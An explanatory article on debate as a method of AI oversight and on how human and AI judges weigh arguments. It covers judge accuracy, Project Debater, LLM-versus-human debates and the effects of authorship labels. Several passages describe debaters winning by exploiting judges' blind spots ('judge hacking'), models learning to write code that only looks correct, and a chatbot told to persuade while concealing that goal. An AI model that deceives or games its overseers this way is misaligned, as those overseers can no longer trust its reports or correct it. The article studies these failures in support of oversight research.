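# How third-party judges evaluate arguments from humans and from AI systems

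## What does a third-party judge do, and why does AI oversight rely on one?

A third-party judge decides between two arguing sides and belongs to neither. Jurors and adjudicators at debating contests are examples. In 2018, three AI safety researchers proposed using such a judge to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue, and a human judge picks the winner. In some later versions, the judge is a weaker AI model. Whether the verdicts deserve trust depends on what persuades the judge, because an argument can win by being right, but also by being fluent, confident, fast, long or full of citations.

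In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Two debaters who had read the story each defended an answer assigned at random. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as verbatim. The stories averaged almost 28,000 characters, so one round could show the judge at most about 1.8% of the text. General knowledge helps little with an invented plot, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The judge had to learn everything else from the debaters, who both wanted to win and one of whom was defending the wrong answer.

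The judge can still compare the debaters' arguments. If one debater quotes a line that appears to settle the question, the other can quote the next sentence, which changes the line's meaning. The judge can also question either side, and ends the debate when another round no longer seems worth the wait.

### Judges, advised users and persuadees

Michael and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which the judge hears from one adviser instead of two debaters. The adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge questions the adviser before choosing. No one involved has a reason to point out what the adviser left out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help and must decide whether to believe the reply (an advised user) is in much the same position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person's questioning of a single model as having the structure of consultancy.

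A persuadee talks directly with someone who is trying to change their mind, usually with no opponent present. The opinion in question is the persuadee's own, which they may have held for years, and nobody has asked them for a verdict. A judge's job is to give a verdict, and researchers often pay judges to do it well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people judge debates about detective stories and paid them an extra 50 cents for naming the real culprit.

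These differences can reverse a result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tuned language models to win more approval from judges that were also language models. Greater persuasiveness led the judges to the right answer more often when two models debated, but less often when a single model advised them. In the debates, the extra skill helped a model more when its answer was correct, whereas no one replied to a skilled adviser with a wrong answer. Evidence that AI systems change minds in private conversation therefore does not show what happens when an equally able opponent replies.

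An AI model also cannot simply replace a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates to both and found the difference described in the title.

### Four ways to score the same debate

Researchers who study arguers and audiences measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. The winner is the side that gets more votes. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known correct answer, so researchers can measure it only when they have an answer key. Attitude shift is how much a person's stated agreement with a claim changes from before the exchange to after it. Quality ratings are scores for the arguing itself. For example, Michael and colleagues had judges rate on a five-point scale how well the debaters answered each other and how good their evidence was.

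An invented case shows how far these measures can diverge. Two debaters argue over whether rust or a flood forced a town to close a bridge. Engineers have found that it was rust, but the judges do not know this. A hundred judges rate how strongly they agree that rust was the cause, from 0 to 100, and the average rises from 25 before the debate to 45 after it. In the final vote, 55 judges choose the flood and 45 choose rust. The judges rate the flood debater 4.4 out of 5 for clarity and the rust debater 3.1.

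The flood debater wins the vote and the ratings. Judge accuracy is 45%, worse than a coin toss. But opinion moved 20 points towards the truth, so measured by attitude shift, the debate helped its audience and the losing debater was more persuasive. If the engineers had found flood damage instead, the debate and the votes would be the same, but accuracy would be 55% and opinion would have moved towards error.

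Careful studies measure persuasiveness separately from judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks its answer, and they average over both assignments of sides because some answers are easier to defend. They need to know the correct answer to compute judge accuracy, but not to compute win rate. Liu and colleagues gave each rhetorical device sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, to distinguish influence from correctness. Carro and colleagues asked the judge for an answer and a confidence score before and after the debate, which shows whether a correct verdict came from the debate or from what the judge already believed.

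A judge's confidence gives researchers more information than a verdict alone. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round they asked for. A judge who stays at 50–50 and asks for no extra rounds scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and then puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, but putting 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe, so researchers can check their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right.

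### Debate as a method of oversight

Much AI training relies on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If the judges reward code that looks right, the model learns to write such code whether or not it runs.

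Scalable oversight methods let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They are most needed for tasks with no answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples. Even where people could check the work, they may lack the time. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count limited attention and throughput among the bottlenecks in human supervision, alongside biased judgement and lack of expertise.

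Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to get more out of the same limited judge. Their game has five steps, which they illustrate with a choice of holiday:

1. Two AI agents receive a question: where should I go on vacation?
2. Each states an answer. One picks Alaska, the other Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.
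4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both agents to win more often.

The reward in the last step can be a fraction. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one player proposes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge model votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

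After training, the system can stop after the second step and give its answer. The original game doesn't force either agent to lie, so both may choose the same answer. Experiments usually assign opposing answers, though, because researchers want to know whether an honest debater wins against an opponent who is trying hard to beat it.

The judge sees only one line of argument out of the enormous number the agents could have pursued. Irving and colleagues argue that one can be enough if both agents play well. If an agent had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, it would have raised it, so if the passport objection fails, that is evidence that the others would fail too.

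### The premise, and the judge inside it

This approach rests on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Counting prime numbers shows why that might be true. Suppose an agent claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge has no time to count them, so the opponent asks the agent for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 173, so at least one is false, and the opponent points to it. The agent then has to split that half in the same way. After ten halvings, they disagree about only a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. A range a thousand times larger would need only ten more halvings.

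Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require. They replace the judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. On its own, *H* can solve problems in the class P. If *H* can check evidence *x* from one agent, the class is NP. With a second agent, the first wins only if there is some *x* such that *H* still accepts for every reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question. Further rounds add further quantifiers, and a debate whose length can grow polynomially reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even though *H* still runs in polynomial time.

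But the theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. The judge can reject the false prime count because it can see that two numbers don't add up and can test one number at the end. A person judging a question about, say, monetary policy may not be able to spot an inconsistency or check the final claim. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

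Irving and colleagues raised several such worries themselves. People show belief bias, which means they rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If a liar opens with a popular falsehood, the opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debate over a long mathematical proof may come down to one small inference in terms the judge doesn't know. Some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, but a debate focuses on one. In their view, admitting that a question is too hard would be fine, but "successful lies could be disastrous."

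Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measured the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. In Go, the most persuasive answer is also the accurate one, because the rules settle who won. In a debate over which immigration policy to choose, a compelling lie might beat the truth. Even in their simplified model, where the judge updates beliefs perfectly but can process only a fixed number of facts, debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also raised the question of whether people could judge accurately when the debaters had superior skill at persuasion and deception.

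In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that nobody could know whether people judge debates well enough without running experiments on people. They described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias reaches better answers than they could have alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed teaches the debaters to confirm it. They suggested, only as an intuition, that if this is right, there may be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They did not claim to know which side of it people are on.

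Machines could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. Their informal trials show how easily the judge can be the weak part of a debate. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt to ask questions, and every judge who later read the transcript chose correctly. Irving and Askell also warned against testing with unpractised debaters, because honesty may beat a clumsy liar but still lose to a skilled one.

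A judge who is accurate on average may still be misled in a debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers a judge who errs on only a small share of the questions people ordinarily meet. Trained debaters may steer the argument toward those questions. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* by Voudouris makes the same point about a judge's "cognitive blind spots."

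### Imitating a superior AI

An experiment on oversight needs debaters who have an advantage over the judge and a question with a known answer. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing an agent that "thinks better" with one that "knows more". This is usually called information asymmetry, where the debaters can see evidence, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. In their first test, the hidden evidence was an image of a handwritten digit, and each debater revealed three pixels. The judge, a small image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. This supports the idea that debate can help a less informed judge, but it doesn't test whether debaters could win by appealing to a judge's prejudices, since a classifier has none.

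Keeping the source from the judge also guards against overestimating how well oversight works. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reports a reanalysis of earlier oversight experiments in which the human evaluators knew things that the models did not. This extra knowledge probably contributed to the good results, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

Having a text that the judge lacks is still only a narrow advantage. Michael and colleagues concede that their findings may not extend to gaps in reasoning or persuasive skill. Carro and colleagues hid no document and instead had a strong model debate in front of people without expertise in the subject. This is closer to the situation that worries researchers, but it is harder to say how large the gap between the model and its judges is.

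The choice of comparison matters as much. In consultancy as Michael and colleagues designed it, the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a deliberate worst case of RLHF. An ordinary AI assistant is wrong less often on most questions and isn't told to defend its errors. So when debate beats consultancy, part of the margin may come from forcing the adviser to lie. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a form of consultancy that doesn't force the adviser to argue for wrong answers and differs from debate only in lacking a critic.

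### When a presentation cue stops working

A judge who cannot check the substance of an argument will look for other signs that it is right, such as presentation cues. A presentation cue is a feature of an argument's delivery, such as length, tone or wording, that can vary while the substance stays the same. Relying on a cue is reasonable if arguments that have it tend to be right.

Some cues can show a judge which person is lying. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two players argue over a photograph that the judge cannot see. A judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest player can list them quickly while a human liar struggles to invent them at that speed. Michael and colleagues had the same problem in written debates. Their dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither speech until both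 were submitted. Both cues work because lying takes a person effort, and the researchers wanted to remove them because an AI might lie without that effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of speakers who are right talk fluently, and 40% of those who are wrong do. If a judge has no prior view and hears a fluent speaker, the judge should put the chance that the speaker is right at 80/(80 + 40), or about 67%. If fluency stops taking effort and the second figure rises to 80%, the chance falls to 50% and fluency carries no information. If wrong speakers work harder at fluency than right ones, it becomes evidence against the speaker. A judge who still uses 67% will trust fluent speakers too much, and an opponent can predict that error.

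Language models can write a polished, technical paragraph as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, and they write so quickly that length takes almost no effort. Polish, jargon and length therefore do little to help a judge tell which answer is correct. Liu and colleagues tested length and jargon, among other devices, on human judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising an AI system during training concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses rather than by being correct.

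Some signals are still hard to fake. In the science fiction debates, debaters could not forge a certified quotation, because the software checked it against the story. But a dishonest debater could still choose which genuine quotations to show.

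## Who wins when an audience judges a human against an AI?

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, on stage in San Francisco. The system argued for the motion "we should subsidize preschools", and Natarajan argued against it. Both learned the topic 15 minutes beforehand. Each had four minutes for an opening speech, four for a second speech and two to sum up. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes between the two votes would win.

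Natarajan won, as support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). But supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, so Project Debater would have won a simple vote on the motion. When IBM asked who had taught the audience more, 58% chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Noam Slonim, who started the project, told Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system outscored people on this question in almost all its debates with them.

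Counting votes gained stops a side from winning just because the audience already agreed with it, but it also puts the more popular side at a disadvantage, because that side has fewer people left to win over. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, point out that Project Debater had only 21% of the audience left to convince, while Natarajan had 87%. Natarajan gained 17 points by winning over about a fifth of the people available to him. Project Debater would have needed to win over about four fifths of those available to it to gain as much.

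The totals show a net shift of 17 points to Natarajan, but they are easy to misread. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) called the contest an apparent draw on the grounds that 17% had changed their minds in each direction. It counted the same shift twice, once as one side's loss and once as the other's gain. In a real draw, the totals would not have changed. The totals also don't show how many people switched. Seventeen in every hundred listeners may have switched to Natarajan, or 25 may have switched to him and eight to the machine.

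About 800 people watched the debate, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, describe an audience of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers at an IBM conference, which is not a cross-section of the public. Everyone could see which speaker was the machine, and Natarajan could use tone and pauses in ways that a synthetic voice could not. According to a slide deck by IBM Research (2019), IBM also picked the motion from a test set based on its chances of producing a meaningful debate. This single vote therefore can't separate the effects of the arguments, the voices, the topic and the audience.

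IBM's other public debates don't settle whether people or AI win. In 2018, Project Debater won one debate and nearly tied another, both before smaller audiences. In a debate on telemedicine, it shifted the opinions of nine people. Mitchell's *Debating with Robots* describes a November 2019 debate at Cambridge in which IBM gave each side one Project Debater and two human speakers. The motion was that AI would bring more harm than good. Because both sides included a machine, the vote didn't compare people with AI.

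### Blind ratings of Project Debater

Slonim and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on one crowd and one topic, so they collected up to nine opening speeches for each of 78 motions, including speeches by Project Debater, expert human debaters and several simpler systems. Fifteen paid annotators reviewed each speech without knowing its source. They imagined themselves in a debate audience and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the speech was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic."

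Project Debater scored well above every other automatic system and close to the human experts, though significantly below them. This result is better evidence than the San Francisco vote because it covers many topics and the annotators weren't shown who wrote each speech. But they rated one speech at a time, so the result doesn't show how well the system answers an opponent, which was the harder task for a system like this.

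Project Debater assembled its speeches from several sources. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported its side and added general arguments that people had written or edited. Before the opponent spoke, it listed claims the opponent might make. It then listened for those claims and chose prepared responses to the ones it detected. Finally, it arranged everything into paragraphs using a template. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it produced arguments about livestock.

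To test the replies, Slonim and colleagues showed annotators three speeches: an opening by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert, and the machine's second speech. Twenty annotators per motion rated whether the first speaker gave a "decent performance." The average was 4 or more out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. Scores fell when the researchers replaced the machine's second speech with one it had produced for a different motion, so the annotators did notice whether a reply was relevant. However, the test had no human debater in the machine's place, so the ratings don't show whether the machine performed as well as an expert would have.

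In a further set of 36 motions, the machine's best-rated debates averaged 1,496 words and its worst-rated 793. The system discarded low-confidence sentences, so a short speech usually meant that it had found little relevant material. The difference therefore doesn't show that annotators rewarded length for its own sake.

### A language model against experienced debaters

Large language models write whole speeches themselves, so they don't have Project Debater's trouble with finding and joining sentences. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each had six turns. The researchers removed the debaters' identities and gave each debate to five independent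 raters, who each named a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality. The researchers also recorded each rater's opinion on the motion before and after the debate.

The model won 51.2% of the time, or 256 of 500 verdicts if every rater gave one. Even if the verdicts were independent, sampling error would put the true rate between about 47% and 56%. But five people judged each debate, so the verdicts weren't independent. If the five always agreed, there would in effect be only 100 verdicts, and the range would widen to about 41% to 61%. The result rules out a large advantage for either side, but it can't show which was slightly better.

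The model ranked 6th on average performance score, behind five people and ahead of 15. The human ranks are less certain because each person took part in only five debates on average, compared with the model's 100. An easy motion or a weak performance could therefore move someone several places.

A rank of 6th also looks better than a win rate of about half. One possible reason is that the model generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. High marks for presentation could raise the model's average score without helping it win many more debates.

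Presentation may still have affected the verdicts. The arguments differed in many ways at once, so a confident tone might have helped the model while something else, such as a weaker reply to an opponent, held it back. The verdict may also have influenced the scores, since a rater who has decided that one side won may then rate it as clearer and more convincing. To find out how confidence affects a verdict, researchers have to change the tone and keep the argument the same.

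The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that was the model or the person. In the invented debate about the bridge, opinion moved one way and the vote went the other, which seems to be less common in practice. There are at least two explanations. The arguments may have changed a rater's mind, and the rater then voted for the side that made them. Or the rater may have picked a winner on skill and then come to agree with that side. In both cases, the change in opinion is not an independent check on the verdict, and a judge who picks the wrong side will probably also leave more inclined to believe it.

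Llama 3.1 405B is now an old model, so its even score against experienced debaters is a poor guide to what current systems can do. By 2025, judges rated speeches by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, according to *Debatable Intelligence* (2025). Project Debater had fallen short of that standard four years earlier. However, the judges rated speeches rather than voting after a full exchange, and the paper is mainly about how well AI models work as judges. Researchers have also tested newer models against elite debaters in one-to-one persuasion, with no third-party judge.

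Some evidence favours humans. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, cite an experiment by Flamino and colleagues from the same year in which people rated AI debaters less convincing than human opponents. Differences in opponent, format, or whether people knew they were hearing an AI may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

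### People agree about arguments more than about winners

A win rate is only as reliable as the verdicts behind it, and two careful people can read the same debate and name different winners. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, measured how often this happens. They collected 38 debates between a person and an AI system and 13 between two AI systems. The human debaters were not professionals and chose their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis.

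The opponent was ordinary ChatGPT in 10 of the debates and GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules in the other 28. The rules specified which moves a debater could make, such as asserting a claim, asking for a reason or withdrawing a commitment, and which replies each move allowed. Before each turn, the model wrote an assessment of the person's position and strategy, then chose its own. An early version challenged nearly every statement the person made, so the researchers limited its questions and specified when it should concede.

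Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some of the debaters were machines. They judged whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, how convincing each argument was, and who had won. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.86 on the questions about arguments, but only 0.41 on who had won.

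The overall verdicts help show how low a kappa of 0.41 is. The annotators gave 39% of the debates to the person and 37% to the AI, and called 24% a draw. Two people who picked at random in those proportions would agree about 35% of the time. Under the simplest version of the formula, a kappa of 0.41 means that the annotators agreed about 61% of the time. This figure is approximate because De Wynter and Yuan used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses. Still, a different annotator would have returned a different result in roughly four cases out of ten.

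Annotators agreed less on the winner partly because choosing one requires weighing the arguments against each other. They rated 51% of the AI's arguments as particularly good, compared with 31% of the human ones, yet the two sides won about equally often. In 27% of cases, the annotators didn't pick the side with the higher total for its arguments. A judge may choose a speaker who made one decisive point over one who made five decent ones. Belluzzo and colleagues also found the model ahead on several ratings but not clearly ahead on wins.

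Participants and annotators disagreed about which system people did better against. Half of the participants who faced ChatGPT thought they had won, compared with 40% of those who faced the model with rules. The annotators judged that people won 30% of the debates against ChatGPT and 44% of those against the model with rules. With only 10 ChatGPT debates, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a system that seems formidable to the person debating it may not look like the winner to someone watching. Only 11% of the people who debated the model with rules said they had changed their position.

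AI models judged the same transcripts differently from people. De Wynter and Yuan used four models as judges, none of which had taken part in the debates. On average, these models gave 62% of the debates to the second player, which was the AI in the debates with people, while the human annotators gave it 37%. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators more than the other models did, but still chose the AI 55% of the time. The models almost never called a draw. In 41% of cases, they named a winner that didn't match their own argument scores, which people did less often. A tournament that used such judges could report that AI systems beat human debaters when a human audience would have judged them equal.

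### When both sides argue well

If two debaters are about equally good, something else has to decide the vote. Wang and colleagues came across this problem while testing TreeDebater, a system that plans its arguments before a debate begins. For each claim it might make, it maps out possible objections, replies to the objections, and so on. It then scores the claim by how well it would survive:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − γ · max *f*ₖ₋₁(*y*)

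The first term is the strength of the claim *x* taken alone. The system subtracts from this the strength of the best available objection *y*, which it calculates in the same way, allowing for replies to that objection. The number *k* sets how many moves ahead the system calculates. The discount γ allows for the chance that the exchange stops early.

Suppose γ is 0.5 (all the numbers here are invented). A striking claim has a strength of 0.9, but an objection to it has a strength of 0.8, so the claim scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A duller claim has a strength of 0.7 and its best objection only 0.2, so it scores 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and TreeDebater would rank it higher.

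TreeDebater's opponent was Agent4Debate, an earlier AI system that had performed about as well as human debaters. Wang and colleagues ran both systems on the same language model, first Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and then DeepSeek-V3. With each model, the systems debated every motion twice, swapping sides, and three people voted before and after each debate. With Gemini, 46% of the votes shifted towards TreeDebater's side and 13% towards Agent4Debate's. With DeepSeek, which made both systems more persuasive, the figures were closer, at 40% and 30%.

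Wang and colleagues then looked at which side of each motion won. In the DeepSeek debates, the opposing side won both times on three of the seven motions, and the supporting side won both times on one, so on those four motions it made no difference which system argued which side. They concluded that when both debaters are reasonably good, the audience relies more on its existing beliefs about the motion than on how well each side argues.

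Seven motions are too few to show this, though it may be right. If every debate were a coin toss with no ties, the same side would win both debates on about half the motions, or three or four of the seven. Even if the pattern is real, it could have other explanations. One side of a motion may have better arguments available. And because Wang and colleagues counted shifts in opinion, the side with fewer supporters at the start had more people to gain, as Natarajan did.

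A second test removed most of these influences. Wang and colleagues stopped a debate partway, had both systems write the next speech for the same side, and asked people to compare the two. Since both speeches argued for the same side, the audience's views on the motion could no longer favour either system. With DeepSeek, TreeDebater won half of these comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest. So people could still tell better arguing from worse on a motion where they might have voted with their prior beliefs.

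Speaking order can also affect the result. In debates on subjective questions with AI models as judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found a significant advantage for whoever spoke second. Natarajan spoke second in every round in San Francisco. It is unknown whether this helped him with a human audience, but if it did, the vote would reflect both speaking order and skill. In the same experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, although judges gave higher quality ratings to arguments that went against the models' beliefs.

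### Votes without an answer key

Whether governments should subsidise preschools depends partly on values, so there is no correct answer to check the audience's verdict against. In iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019), Ranit Aharonov, who managed the project, contrasts it with earlier AI contests that had factual questions and a clear winner. A vote on such a motion can still measure how well one debater persuades that kind of audience compared with another, if the researchers hide who is speaking, swap the sides and use enough motions and judges. Belluzzo and colleagues' result is useful for this reason. It means a debate's audience could not rely on experienced people to out-argue even a 2024 model.

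A win rate doesn't show how accurate the judges are. Suppose a model and a person hold 100 debates on questions with correct answers, and each defends the correct answer in 50 of them. A judge who always picks the correct answer gives the model 50 wins. A judge who picks at random gives it about 50, and a judge who always picks the wrong answer gives it the 50 debates in which it was wrong. The model's win rate is about 50% with all three judges, but their accuracy is 100%, about 50% and 0%.

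Agreement between judges wouldn't reveal the difference either, because judges who all fall for the same trick also agree. Low agreement is more informative, because when two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong.

A program can win at Go with moves that nobody understands, but a debater has to convince people. Slonim and colleagues therefore thought it implausible that a machine could win a debate with a strategy its audience cannot follow. This is a reasonable point about arguments that are too complicated, but it doesn't cover arguments that are easy to follow and wrong.

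Even a debate about values contains factual claims that can be checked. In San Francisco, Project Debater quoted the former Australian prime minister Gough Whitlam in praise of preschools and dated the quote to 1973. The iTnews reporter traced it to a 1972 speech. The mistake was trivial, but a serious one could have passed the same way, because the audience voted only on whether it agreed with the motion and who had taught it more. Slonim told Amer he believed that when listeners hear a machine quote numbers and specific facts, they assume these are reliable.

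## Does knowing that a machine wrote the argument change the verdict?

The audience in San Francisco could see which debater was the machine, whereas Belluzzo and colleagues hid authorship from their raters. People may mark an argument down because a machine wrote it, or defer to it because they think the machine knows more than they do. Both reactions depend on people knowing or guessing who the author is, so how well they can tell also matters.

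### The same text under different labels

Researchers isolate dislike of a machine author by keeping the text the same and varying only what they tell readers about who wrote it. Palmer and Spirling (2024) collected arguments about US politics from online workers and from a language model, then asked other online workers which were stronger. Judges who weren't told who wrote the arguments found the model's at least as convincing as the human ones. Judges who were told preferred the human arguments.

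In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) looked at whether authorship labels affect how well people spot bad reasoning. They showed 505 Americans 32 reader comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment (human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance) or no labels, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5.

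Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label. The human label therefore made people more lenient, but only towards bad reasoning, and the AI label made them no harsher than they were with no label. People were about as confident in these lenient ratings as in their others. If the same happens in a debate between a person and a machine, judges will be more lenient towards the person's weak arguments than the machine's.

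An AI label doesn't reliably make readers more careful. The Debrief describes a study in which the label made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

The effect may also depend on whether people are comparing humans with machines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing both human and AI profiles. Palmer and Spirling's judges made such a comparison. Nahar and colleagues' participants saw one label throughout, and the AI label changed little for them, although the human label still had an effect.

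AI judges don't respond to labels consistently. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant difference between any two labels. But in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 AI models favoured literary passages labelled as human, as people did. The tasks may explain the differing results, since a fallacy is easier to identify than a faithful imitation of a writer's style.

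### Lower ratings and smaller attitude shifts

A reader can think less of an author and still accept the argument. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but thought no less of the advice and were just as willing to use it. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects otherwise.

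In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured directly how much a message changed readers' attitudes. In 2024, they had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

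The AI label reduced this shift by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of 2.89 to an increase of 0.80. That range includes no effect, but also a loss of over a quarter of the message's influence. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference. Ratings of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly either. However, the labels described both the human and the AI as experts, so a plain "written by AI" label might have reduced the shift more. The messages also concerned policies that few people felt strongly about.

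Studies of persuasion among people who hold a belief more firmly have produced conflicting results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert." Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

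Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories with 554 people, some of whom discussed an unrelated topic as a control. They expected the AI label to help, partly because earlier research had found people more open to opposing views from a machine. Instead, confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants also rated their partner as more neutral when they thought it was a person.

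Part of that gap may arise because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. They had no reason to exclude doubters from the AI group. Someone who sees through a cover story may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 people hadn't changed their minds at all, including them would have cut the average fall from 13 points to about 9, close to the AI group's 7. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis and found no difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the health topic and growing wariness of AI may also explain why their result differed.

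### Knowing what the arguer wants

People seem to respond more to an arguer's purpose than to whether it is a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and conceal that goal.

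People learned nothing new from the AI label, since 98–99% of every group recognised that they were talking to a chatbot. Participants who had read the instructions, which did contain new information, argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The experiment can't show whether the persuasive goal or the order to hide it mattered more, because everyone in the third group learned of both.

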